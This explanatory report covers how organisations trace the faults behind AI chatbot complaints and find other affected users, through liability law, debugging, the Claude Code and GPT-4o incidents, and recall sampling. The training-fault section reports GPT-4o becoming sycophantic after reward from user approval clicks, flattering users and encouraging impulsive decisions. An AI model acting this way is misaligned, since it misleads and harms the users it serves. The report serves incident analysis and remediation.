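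Those safeguards must "correct observed or reported misuse", including ways around earlier safeguards. One person's report can therefore oblige a provider to change the system for everyone. Even here, the provider does not have to find and notify the other people whose images the system has already produced.

### Liability, voluntary standards and US law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise later if they could have prevented them, for example with a safety update. A manufacturer that learns of a dangerous fault from one report and doesn't fix it therefore takes a considerable risk.

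But the directive compensates people who claim, and does not require the manufacturer to find others who were harmed. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the airline's sixty customers would get nothing under it. A court may also consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective. Although a recall does not prove a defect, a cautious legal department may still see this rule as a reason not to disclose the failure.

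The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations should manage their AI systems, comes closer to addressing people who never complained. Adopting it is voluntary unless a contract requires it. Under clause 10.2, when a *nonconformity* (a failure to meet a requirement) occurs, the organisation must correct it, deal with its consequences and determine its causes. It must also find out whether similar nonconformities exist or could occur, and later check whether its corrective action worked.

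Under this clause, the airline would treat the complaint as a sign of other wrong answers and look for them. This applies only if the wrong answer counts as a nonconformity, which depends on the requirements the airline has set itself. "Deal with the consequences" could mean paying back all sixty customers, but the clause doesn't explicitly require that. An annex to the standard includes a plan for telling users about incidents, although an organisation can leave it out if it justifies doing so. A customer can therefore learn from a certificate that the company has a process for finding similar failures, but very little about whether the company would contact her.

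US federal law has no general equivalent of the FCA's rules. The clearest duty falls on vehicle manufacturers, which must notify owners when they find a safety defect and repair it free of charge. Even that duty fits driverless taxis poorly, because Waymo itself operated the cars whose software it recalled. Lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which helps some people notice a mistake, but this rule does not require lenders to re-examine old rejections.

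People who never complained usually depend on a class action or a regulator's order, such as the one that made the "robot lawyer" company DoNotPay notify past subscribers. Both follow an investigation. An American company that discovers on its own that its chatbot gave false answers can often correct it without telling anyone, unless its industry has its own rules.

### When many deployers share one model

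The airline's chatbot runs on another company's model, so each company has only part of what a full repair requires. The airline has the prompt, the help pages and the records that connect conversations to bookings. It can correct a wrong page within hours and search for customers who received the wrong figure. The model's provider has the training data, and only it can retrain the model. But it does not know the airline's refund policy, so it can't tell from a conversation that "90 days" is false.

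How long each company keeps its logs matters a great deal. If the airline deleted conversations after 30 days, the complainant's own conversation could be gone before she discovered the mistake. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply, because the chatbot is not high-risk. The provider may have copies, but providers often keep business customers' data only briefly, and some contracts forbid them to keep it at all. Under the European Union's amendment, the AI Office can now order a company to retain data for the systems the Office supervises, but someone must first know there is something to investigate.

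Suppose the cause is the model's tendency to invent plausible numbers, and three hundred businesses that use the model each receive one complaint. Each business sees what looks like an isolated error, and the provider can see the pattern only if they pass the complaints on. The airline should therefore first check its own help pages and prompt and correct any mistakes. If the error persists, it should send the provider the model version, the time, the settings and the conversation, without the customer's name or booking number.

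The provider can then test whether the fault appears elsewhere and warn every deployer that might have it, even those that have reported nothing. Each deployer has to search its own logs and contact its own affected customers, including those who never complained, because the provider generally does not know who those customers are.

The FCA's *DISP 1 Treating complainants fairly* keeps UK financial firms responsible for complaints about work they outsource to a third-party processor, so a bank could not refer a misled customer to the company that made its model. If a firm finds that another firm in the distribution chain caused the harm, it must also notify that firm promptly. But a model provider is not usually part of that chain, so the bank may have to rely on its contract to get the provider to investigate, explain the fault or repair the model. Articles 20 and 26 of the EU AI Act will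 require providers and the organisations using their systems to notify each other, but only for high-risk systems.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a broader flaw-reporting system for general-purpose AI, modelled on how security researchers report software vulnerabilities. They point out that a flaw in one AI system often appears in others. They recommend a standard report form so that recipients can reproduce and prioritise the problem. Providers would run disclosure programmes covering more than security bugs and would promise not to sue people who report flaws in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to all the companies it might concern.

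The flaw-reporting system proposed by Longpre and colleagues would help most with the provider's half of the problem. An airline could report the invented numbers once, and a hotel chain using the same model could find out without waiting for its own guests to complain. But the proposal is mainly about outside researchers, who have the time and skill to document a flaw, while an airline customer who lost a refund usually has only a screenshot. Longpre and colleagues also argue for the system without testing it. Even if it worked well, its reports would go to companies, and each company would still have to decide whether to tell the people affected.

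| Duty | Who holds it | What triggers it | Does it cover people who have not complained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and correct root causes (DISP 1.3.3R, binding) | UK financial firm | Recurring or systemic problems found in handling complaints | They benefit from the repair, but the rule does not mention redress |
| Consider proactive redress (DISP 1.3.6G, guidance) | UK financial firm | A recurring or systemic problem from any source | Yes, but as guidance |
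| Rectify harm and explain it to the customer (PRIN 2A.2 and 2A.10, binding) | UK financial firm | The firm identifies foreseeable harm to retail customers | Yes |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall (AI Act, Article 20; from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider of a high-risk system | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | The repair covers them, but nobody has to tell them |
| Monitor, warn and suspend use (Article 26; same dates) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Signs of danger, or a serious incident | No notice that the system failed |
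| Monitor performance and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73; probably no effect before December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system, sometimes the deployer | Continuous monitoring; a serious incident | Authorities receive the report, individuals do not |
| Prevent and correct sexual images made without consent (Article 5; since 2 December 2026) | Provider | Foreseeable output, or observed or reported misuse | The repair covers them, but nobody has to tell them |
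| Compensate damage (Product Liability Directive; products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Manufacturer, including software makers | A defect that causes injury, property damage or loss of data | Only if they claim |
| Look for similar nonconformities (ISO/IEC 42001, clause 10.2; voluntary) | Organisation that adopts the standard | A failure to meet a requirement | The search may find them, but the clause does not require notice |
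| Notify owners and repair the defect (US vehicle law) | Vehicle manufacturer | A safety defect | Yes, if they own the vehicle |

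## How is the fault behind a complaint found?

Under both Britain's financial rules and the ISO standard, an organisation should find out why a failure happened, but neither gives a method for doing this with a chatbot. Engineers start from one recorded conversation and change one part of the system at a time until the error disappears. Once they know the cause, they know what to repair and who else may have received a bad answer.

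### Where a fault can sit

When the airline customer asks how long she has to claim a refund, the airline's software first searches the help pages for relevant passages, a step called *retrieval*. It adds those passages and the conversation so far to the prompt, then sends the prompt to the provider. The provider's servers compute a reply using the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers fixed during training, and send it back. The airline's software may then filter or shorten the reply before the customer sees it. A fault at any of these points could produce "90 days".

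| Layer | Evidence that points to it | Who the failure class includes |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | The model received a passage containing the wrong figure | Everyone whose answer drew on that page |
| Retrieval | The right page exists, but the search returned a different one or nothing | Customers whose questions lead to the same bad search |
| Prompt | The error stops when engineers remove or reword an instruction | Users whose questions the instruction affected while it was in force |
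| Surrounding software | The model's reply was right but the displayed one was wrong, or the error needs a particular sequence of actions | Users who met those conditions on an affected version |
| Serving infrastructure | The same request succeeds on some servers and fails on others | People whose requests went to the bad servers, whatever they asked |
| Model weights | The error persists with a correct page, a minimal prompt and healthy servers | Potentially users of every product built on that model |

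Some errors happen only when two faults occur together. Suppose the search finds nothing about refunds for a cancelled connection, and the model makes up a plausible number. Repairing the search would stop this error, but the model would still make up a number the next time a page was missing.

Studies of reported bugs suggest that ordinary software causes a large share of failures. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures reported by people running or fine-tuning DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models on their own machines. Most were crashes. Of the 239 cases where the model ran but behaved wrongly, 29% came from incompatible software and other problems with the computing environment, another 29% from users' own configuration and coding mistakes, and 26% from bugs in the code, many of them in the step that converts text into units the model can process.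 The remaining 15% came from data problems, mostly from storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) attributes 37.3% of more than 3,800 bugs reported in three coding assistants to configuration errors or faulty connections between programs.

These figures probably understate faults in the weights. Both studies used public bug trackers, where developers report what is visibly broken. The bad outputs Yu and colleagues counted were mostly garbled, repetitive or cut short, and their list of causes has no category for a tendency learned in training. Ordinary users complain about different things. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, analysed Reddit discussions of seven chatbots and found that users most often raised problems of validity and reliability, a category that includes false answers. But they classified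 what users experienced, and a Reddit post seldom contains enough information to identify the cause.

### Working back from one conversation

The first step is to preserve the record, because a screenshot leaves out most of what the model received. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators need: the complete input, including any outside material such as web pages; the model's reasoning and planned actions; its output; and the inputs and outputs of other components, such as filters. The airline should also save the model version and settings, and the help page as it stood on the day of the conversation, because someone may have edited the page since.

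Engineers then try to reproduce the error by running the saved input again, more than once because the error may not appear every time. In the invented example, 250 of the 900 customers who asked about the deadline (28%) got the wrong answer. If the complainant's question goes wrong at that rate, a single replay has a 72% chance of giving the right answer, and an engineer might conclude that she misread the original. Ten replays have about a 96% chance of showing the error at least once. If a fault appears in only one reply in 200, engineers need about 600 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it.

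Once engineers can reproduce the error at will, they change one thing at a time. They might replay the conversation 100 times with the original help page and get 28 wrong answers, then 100 times with a corrected page and get none. The page is then almost certainly responsible, although 100 right answers in a row are still possible with an error rate of up to about 3%. If correcting the page makes no difference, they put the old one back and change something else. They could bypass the search by giving the model the right passage directly, or delete a line of the prompt. With the provider's help, they can also send the request to different servers.

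This method can miss faults that arise from a combination of instructions. If two instructions are harmless alone but cause the error together, removing either one stops the error, so both appear to be at fault. If either instruction is enough to cause the error by itself, removing only one changes nothing. Testing five suspect lines one by one takes six versions of the prompt, including the original, while testing every combination takes 2⁵ = 32.

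Engineers can narrow the search by finding the earliest conversation containing the error and comparing its date with a log of changes to the help pages, prompt, software, model and servers. They should use the date of the conversation rather than the complaint, since the airline customer discovered the mistake weeks after reading it. A change made shortly before the first error may not have caused it, so they undo the change in a test copy of the system and check whether the error goes away.

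### Three faults that looked like one

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes. They affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague and inconsistent decline. (Sonnet and Opus are models in Anthropic's Claude family.)

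| Change | In force | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Prompt instruction limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

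Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium" because at "high" the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Internal tests suggested that "medium" was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Users could switch back, and Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change after more complaints. It could find this fault without debugging, by reconsidering a decision that had seemed reasonable.

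The second fault was a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new message, so that the model can see why it made each edit. The service also keeps a temporary copy of recent conversations, called a cache, so that it doesn't have to process them from the beginning every time. That copy would have expired after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to reduce processing by dropping the old reasoning once, when the user came back after that long. Because of the bug, the software dropped it again on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning.

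Suppose a programmer using an AI model to reorganise a database takes a long lunch halfway through. That morning, the model had worked out that one column must keep its old name because a payroll program reads it. After lunch, the model still has access to its edits but not the reasoning behind them, and a few messages later it renames the column. Users described this sort of behaviour as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

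Anthropic believes the same bug also made some users reach their usage limits sooner than expected. A cache helps only if the earlier part of the conversation stays the same, and removing the reasoning changed it, so the service had to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused. A support department that sorts complaints by topic would probably send "it keeps forgetting" to the product team and "my allowance runs out too fast" to billing, and nobody would connect the two.

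Staff had trouble reproducing the bug because it appeared only in sessions left idle and a server experiment running only inside the company interfered with their tests. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later asked its models to review the code changes responsible. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. That result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew where the bug was and did not say how often such a review would flag harmless code.

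The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses, and no more than 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no regressions. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a technique called *ablation*. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction. Anthropic also said the instruction had caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

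A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model normally completes 70% of its test tasks and a bad instruction lowers this to 67%, engineers need roughly 3,800 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They need fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Dave Kennedy, the head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). That is compatible with Anthropic's 3% figure, which was for one part of the prompt on one evaluation.

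The dates also help sort individual complaints. A bad session on 30 March could have come from the lower effort setting, the caching bug or both, but by 9 April only the caching bug remained. None of the three changes was in effect on 13 April, so a complaint about that day would need another explanation, unless the user was still running an older version of the program.

Anthropic's early explanations made the problem harder for users to understand. According to Nolan, the company at first implied that nothing was wrong, and later said it had made changes to reduce delays and respond to feedback about token use (tokens are the pieces of text that models process). This later explanation accounted for the lower effort setting but not the forgetfulness. An explanation that is true for some complainants can make the others look mistaken. Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency, and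 said its review of the incident documented the causes in full.

Users who had their own records could investigate independently. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found. InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user still found the length instructions in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. If the user is right, the last date in the table is too early for at least some users.

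### How a small share of requests reached many users

A similar episode had affected Claude eight months earlier, but the faults then were in the servers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. One began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for very long conversations. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, which unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

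About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, a much higher figure than the 0.8% of messages because people send many messages. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of going astray, a user who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one bad one. At 16%, two messages would be enough. But the messages were not independent, because the routing was "sticky" and once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore probably had long stretches of bad replies while others noticed nothing. A deployer that wants to know how many people a fault reached has to count the people affected, because the percentage of bad requests can be very misleading.

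The misrouting rate also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Such a large difference between platforms running the same model is good evidence that the fault was not in the weights.

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine adjustment. The adjustment had only made an older routing mistake worse, so undoing it would presumably have brought the error rate back to around 0.8% and quietened most of the complaints without fixing the mistake. A lookback starting on 29 August would also have missed the mistake's first 24 days, before the problem became noticeable.

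The second bug, a wrong server setting, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip, and it sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers switched on their debugging tools. They sensibly reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, but they never reproduced the bug there, so nobody knows how many Sonnet 4 users it affected.

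InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Anthropic as saying that the bugs produced a "confusing mix of reports". Anthropic's count of the bugs changed as it investigated. On 9 September, its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as resolved. Three days later Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of them, and its postmortem on 17 September listed three bugs. Anyone who had used the first announcement to search for affected users would have had to search again.

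Privacy rules also slowed the work. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that internal controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. The controls protected users but also kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Deployers face the same trade-off, and the simplest way to ease it is to ask the person complaining for permission to examine the whole conversation. This helps find the fault but doesn't identify affected people who never complained.

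### When training causes the fault

A fault in a model's weights is harder to isolate than one in code, because engineers cannot delete the responsible line and try again. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to the combined effect of several training changes. In the affected stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to improve memory and give the model fresher information. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed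 that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the clicks had probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it is weaker evidence than Anthropic got by removing lines from the prompt. A comparable test would require retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and OpenAI reported no such experiment.

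Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none of them specifically flagged sycophancy. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users in the trial liked it, and later described that decision as a mistake.

The trial also had a weakness that better statistics would not have fixed. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of clicks. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well on that measure. The testers' unease was vague, but it was independent of the training signal.

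OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this before it understood the cause because it still had a model without the fault. For a serious failure, it is usually right to restore the earlier version before looking for the cause, provided that engineers keep the faulty version for study.

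After the rollback, it was still unclear who had been affected. The update could have reached anyone who used GPT-4o during those few days, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many of their conversations were presumably harmless. Unlike an error in a refund deadline, flattery is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much of it makes a reply part of the failure class.

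OpenAI traced another fault more precisely, after its models started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures for no good reason. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response. The cause was a reward signal that had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures.

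But a third of the goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, because later training had spread the habit. A search limited to Nerdy conversations would have missed them. The fault also continued after OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but according to its report *Where the goblins came from*, its next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than the model before it.

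## How are the other affected outputs found?

A deployer can look for the other affected outputs in its records or in the text of past conversations, usually depending on the cause of the fault. If a faulty help page or software update caused the wrong answers, the logs can show which conversations used it. Logs don't show this for a habit that a model learned in training. Mentions of goblins by OpenAI's model had spread well beyond the personality that first encouraged them, so counting them required searching what the model had written.

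### Searching by records

Suppose the airline's engineers find the wrong deadline on a help page that was online from 3 March to 14 April. They search the database for every conversation in those six weeks in which the assistant's search returned that page, and find 1,400. Any of these customers could have been given the wrong deadline, although most were given the right one or asked about something else on the page. At a minute per conversation, one employee could read all 1,400 in about 23 hours and pick out the 400 customers whom the assistant had told "90 days".

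The search is simple, but it requires a log of which passages the model received. If the airline had kept only the text of its conversations, it would have to go through 200,000 of them. It should also log the time, the account, the server, and the versions of the model, prompt and software.

The start date should come from the change log, not the first complaint. Anthropic's routing mistake of August 2025, for example, affected users for 24 days before complaints rose. The end date can also be wrong, because some users keep running an old version after the repair.

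When the records narrow the search to a small number of outputs, it is simplest to check them all. In 2023 the technology site CNET learned of substantial errors in one article written by its in-house AI tool. It audited all 77 articles from the same trial and corrected 41, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. CNET's editor said that only a "small number" needed substantial correction, and some of the other fixes were minor, such as completing a company's name.

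### Searching by meaning

If the help page was right and the cause is the model's tendency to invent numbers, the failure class also includes made-up fees, processing times and voucher expiry dates, and no field in the log marks them.

A search for "90 days" would miss "three months" and "you have until 3 August", and it would catch correct statements about other things that do last 90 days. Lawyers face the same problem in lawsuits, where each side may have to find the relevant emails among hundreds of thousands and hand them over. They measure a search by its *precision*, the share of flagged items that belong to the class, and its *search recall*, the share of the class that the search found. (Lawyers just say "recall", but it is unrelated to a product recall.) In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, a polemic against bad practice in this field, Grossman and Cormack (2021) suggest that one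 keyword query might achieve 70% search recall and 20% precision, and another 20% search recall and 70% precision, but that a single query probably can't reach 70% on both.

*Embeddings* can match replies that are worded differently. An embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The airline could embed every reply and retrieve those closest to the one the complainant received, which would find replies with "three months" as well as "90 days". But embeddings capture what a sentence is about much better than whether it is true. "You have 30 days to claim" and "you have 90 days to claim" are nearly the same sentence, so the search would also return correct replies.

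*Clustering* sorts the embedded replies into groups without anyone specifying what to look for. One group might be about voucher expiry dates, which no customer has complained about. Staff can read a few replies from each group to learn how far the fault extends, although clustering doesn't identify which replies are wrong.

The airline can have a second language model judge every conversation. It should give the judge its actual rules and the passages the assistant received, and have it check whether the reply contains a figure that neither supports. Without this material, the judge can only assess whether a figure is plausible, and "90 days" is a plausible refund deadline, which is presumably why the first model produced it. Using the same model as both assistant and judge makes this worse, because the judge is then likely to accept the same falsehoods the assistant produces.

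People then read the answers the judge flags. A stricter judge catches more of the wrong answers but also flags more of the right ones, so people have more to read.

If the airline applies these methods one after another, each step loses some of what the previous step kept. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of those that remain. The whole process therefore finds only 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% of the relevant documents. It is usually better to run the automatic searches side by side and review anything that either of them finds. Two searches that find 70% and 80% of the wrong answers would together find 94% if their misses are independent, because only 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% escape both. However, reviewers have more to read, and the gain is smaller if both searches miss the same kind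 of answer.

### Estimating how many the search missed

Suppose the airline runs such a search on its 200,000 refund conversations and it flags 3,000. Reviewers read all 3,000 and confirm that 2,400 contain an invented figure, so the precision is 2,400 / 3,000 = 80%. These 2,400 may not include every affected customer, because the reviewers didn't read the conversations that the search left unflagged.

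It can't know that, however carefully it reads the 3,000. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no amount of checking inside the flagged pile can put a useful limit on the number of errors outside it. Suppose two airlines have identical flagged piles, but the unflagged conversations are all fine at one and all wrong at the other. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations see the same thing at both airlines, so they must reach the same conclusion, which is badly mistaken at one of them.

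The airline therefore has to read some of the 197,000 conversations that the search did not flag. Its reviewers take a random sample of 2,000 and find 4 more invented figures.

| Pile | Conversations | Read by staff | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Not flagged | 197,000 | 2,000 | 4 found, about 394 implied |

Four in 2,000 is 0.2%, and 0.2% of 197,000 is 394. The failure class would then contain about 2,794 conversations. The search found 2,400 of them, so its recall would be about 86%.

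This estimate is rough because it rests on four conversations. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from roughly 107 to 1,010, which puts search recall between about 70% and 96%. If the search had missed 1,010, the sample should have contained about ten of them, and the chance of finding four or fewer would be 2.5%. If it had missed 107, the sample should have contained about one, and the chance of finding four or more would be 2.5%.

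Even if the sample had contained no errors, there could still have been some among the other unflagged conversations. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations is wrong, the chance that 2,000 random ones are all fine is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/2,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, meaning that after *n* clean results, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For the airline, that is 0.15%, or about 300 people. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that small samples of this kind can give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

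Lawyers call this sample an *elusion test*, because it measures how many relevant documents eluded the search. The law firm Sidley describes one from a patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan. The two sides disagreed about whether one of them had handed over all its relevant emails, and an order they agreed with a court-appointed expert required elusion testing. According to a ruling published by FindLaw, the company Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents its search had left out and found two more that it should have produced. By the same arithmetic, that implies about 490 missed documents, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,780.

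*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains the choice of sample size. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". But 2% of the airline's unflagged pile is 3,940 conversations, more than the whole failure class. Grossman and Cormack say that samples of this size can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

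The elusion rate also makes the search look more effective than it is. An error rate of 0.2% among the leftovers is less impressive given that the rate was only 1.4% before the search.

More reading narrows the range slowly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that with any auditing method, halving the number of missed items one wants to rule out roughly doubles the sample needed. To be 95% confident that fewer than 100 wrong answers remain, the airline would have to read about 5,800 unflagged conversations and find no wrong answers. With about 394 still unflagged, it would expect to find about a dozen, so it would need a better search before it could pass that test.

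The airline can get a more precise estimate without reading more conversations by sampling only where the errors can be. An invented figure can occur only in a reply that contains a figure. If 40,000 of the unflagged conversations contain one (in digits or in words), the airline can draw its 2,000 from those. It would then expect to find about 20 errors, rather than the 4 it found before, and the range for search recall would narrow to roughly 80% to 91%.

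If three of the four misses gave a calendar date where the search looked for a number of days, engineers can change the search to recognise dates and run it again. But they can't use the same sample to show that the new version works, because they built it to catch those misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample for each new version, and they point out that even knowing only whether the last version passed or failed makes the old sample unreliable for testing the next.

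All these calculations assume that the reviewers are right. If they spot only 80% of the invented figures they read, there were probably five where they found four, and the estimate of those missed rises from 394 to about 490. Some of the 600 flagged conversations they cleared may also contain invented figures. If 100 of them do, search recall is 83%, not 86%. The lawyers' association ACEDS makes this point in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well as the leftovers.

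Reviewers also do worse when they know whether the search flagged a conversation, because they expect the unflagged ones to be fine. Grossman and Cormack compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. The remedy is to shuffle flagged and unflagged conversations together and hide which is which. It is even more important that a person read the sample with the airline's rules to hand. The model that did the searching would probably miss the same errors again, which would make recall look close to 100%.

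Careful reviewers are more reliable on some questions than on others. According to Grossman and Cormack, if one legal expert read an entire collection and a second expert graded the work, the first would score only about 65% on both recall and precision, because experts disagree about what is relevant. Reviewers would likewise disagree about what counts as flattery, but much less about whether a refund deadline is 30 days or 90.

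### A law firm checks every citation

In May 2025, lawyers from the American firm Butler Snow, defending a former head of Alabama's prisons, filed two motions with five false citations. A partner had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them without checking. The prisoner who was suing noticed the false citations, and the judge ordered the lawyers to explain themselves.

At the hearing, the firm's general counsel said the firm had found nothing similar in nine filings from three other cases. That was weak reassurance, because even if the nine had been a random sample, nine clean filings would be compatible with false citations in up to 28% of the rest.

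Butler Snow (2025) told the court that the firm then widened its search to every case in Alabama's federal courts, and in the appeals court above them, in which any of five lawyers had appeared on a filing since April 2023. Of these 52 cases, 40 contained citations to check. The firm examined every citation in them and found no more invented citations. It also paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the work using its own procedures. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and also found no more.

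The two firms read everything within the chosen scope, so there is no sampling error. A false citation would have been missed only if two separate teams had both overlooked it. A made-up case is also unusually easy to check, since a lawyer can look it up in a database.

The review helped the people it examined. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), the judge publicly reprimanded three of the lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. But the two reviews reassured her that she did not need to suspend them, and she released the firm without sanction. An organisation that fears liability may therefore benefit from a lookback, at least when the matter is already before a judge.

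However, the result depends heavily on where the firm chose to look. The review covered a generous period, starting when the lawyers joined Butler Snow, nearly a year before the partner says he started using AI products. Its geographic scope was narrower. The head of the practice group was due at a hearing in a Georgia case the day after the Alabama hearing, and the three sanctioned lawyers had also worked on a similar case for Maryland's state government, as Legal Tech News' *After Judge Boots Butler Snow Attys Over Faulty Citations* (2025) reports. The review covered neither case. It also left out state courts and documents that lawyers never file, such as the mediation statements that the group's head had skimmed himself.

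The review also covered only five people at a firm with more than 350 lawyers. That scope makes sense if the fault was one partner's carelessness. But the group's head told the judge that his team did not routinely check citations a senior colleague had added. If that habit was the fault, the review should have included anyone at the firm who worked the same way. Butler Snow called the episode "an isolated event", and carefully limited its claim to these lawyers and Alabama's federal courts. The evidence for that limited claim is very good, but there is little evidence about the rest of the firm.

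### Reviews that found more

Another American firm, Goldberg Segalla, fared much worse. It represented the Chicago Housing Authority, which had lost a $24 million verdict over lead paint. According to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Jordan v. CHA* (2025), the problem first surfaced when the other side could not find one case cited in the firm's post-trial motion. In June 2025 the firm conceded the mistake and wrote that an "exhaustive investigation" had traced it to one attorney's use of AI. At a hearing in July, its lead lawyer repeatedly told the judge that only one case was involved.

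The opposing lawyers then went through the filings. In the same motion, they found 14 places where the firm had cited cases for points those cases did not establish. The firm had cited one ruling as upholding a cut in damages, although that lawsuit had never gone to trial. The lawyers also found seven wrong citations or false quotations in a second filing, and five more in a third, along with another invented case. The firm accepted some of these errors but blamed AI only for the two invented cases.

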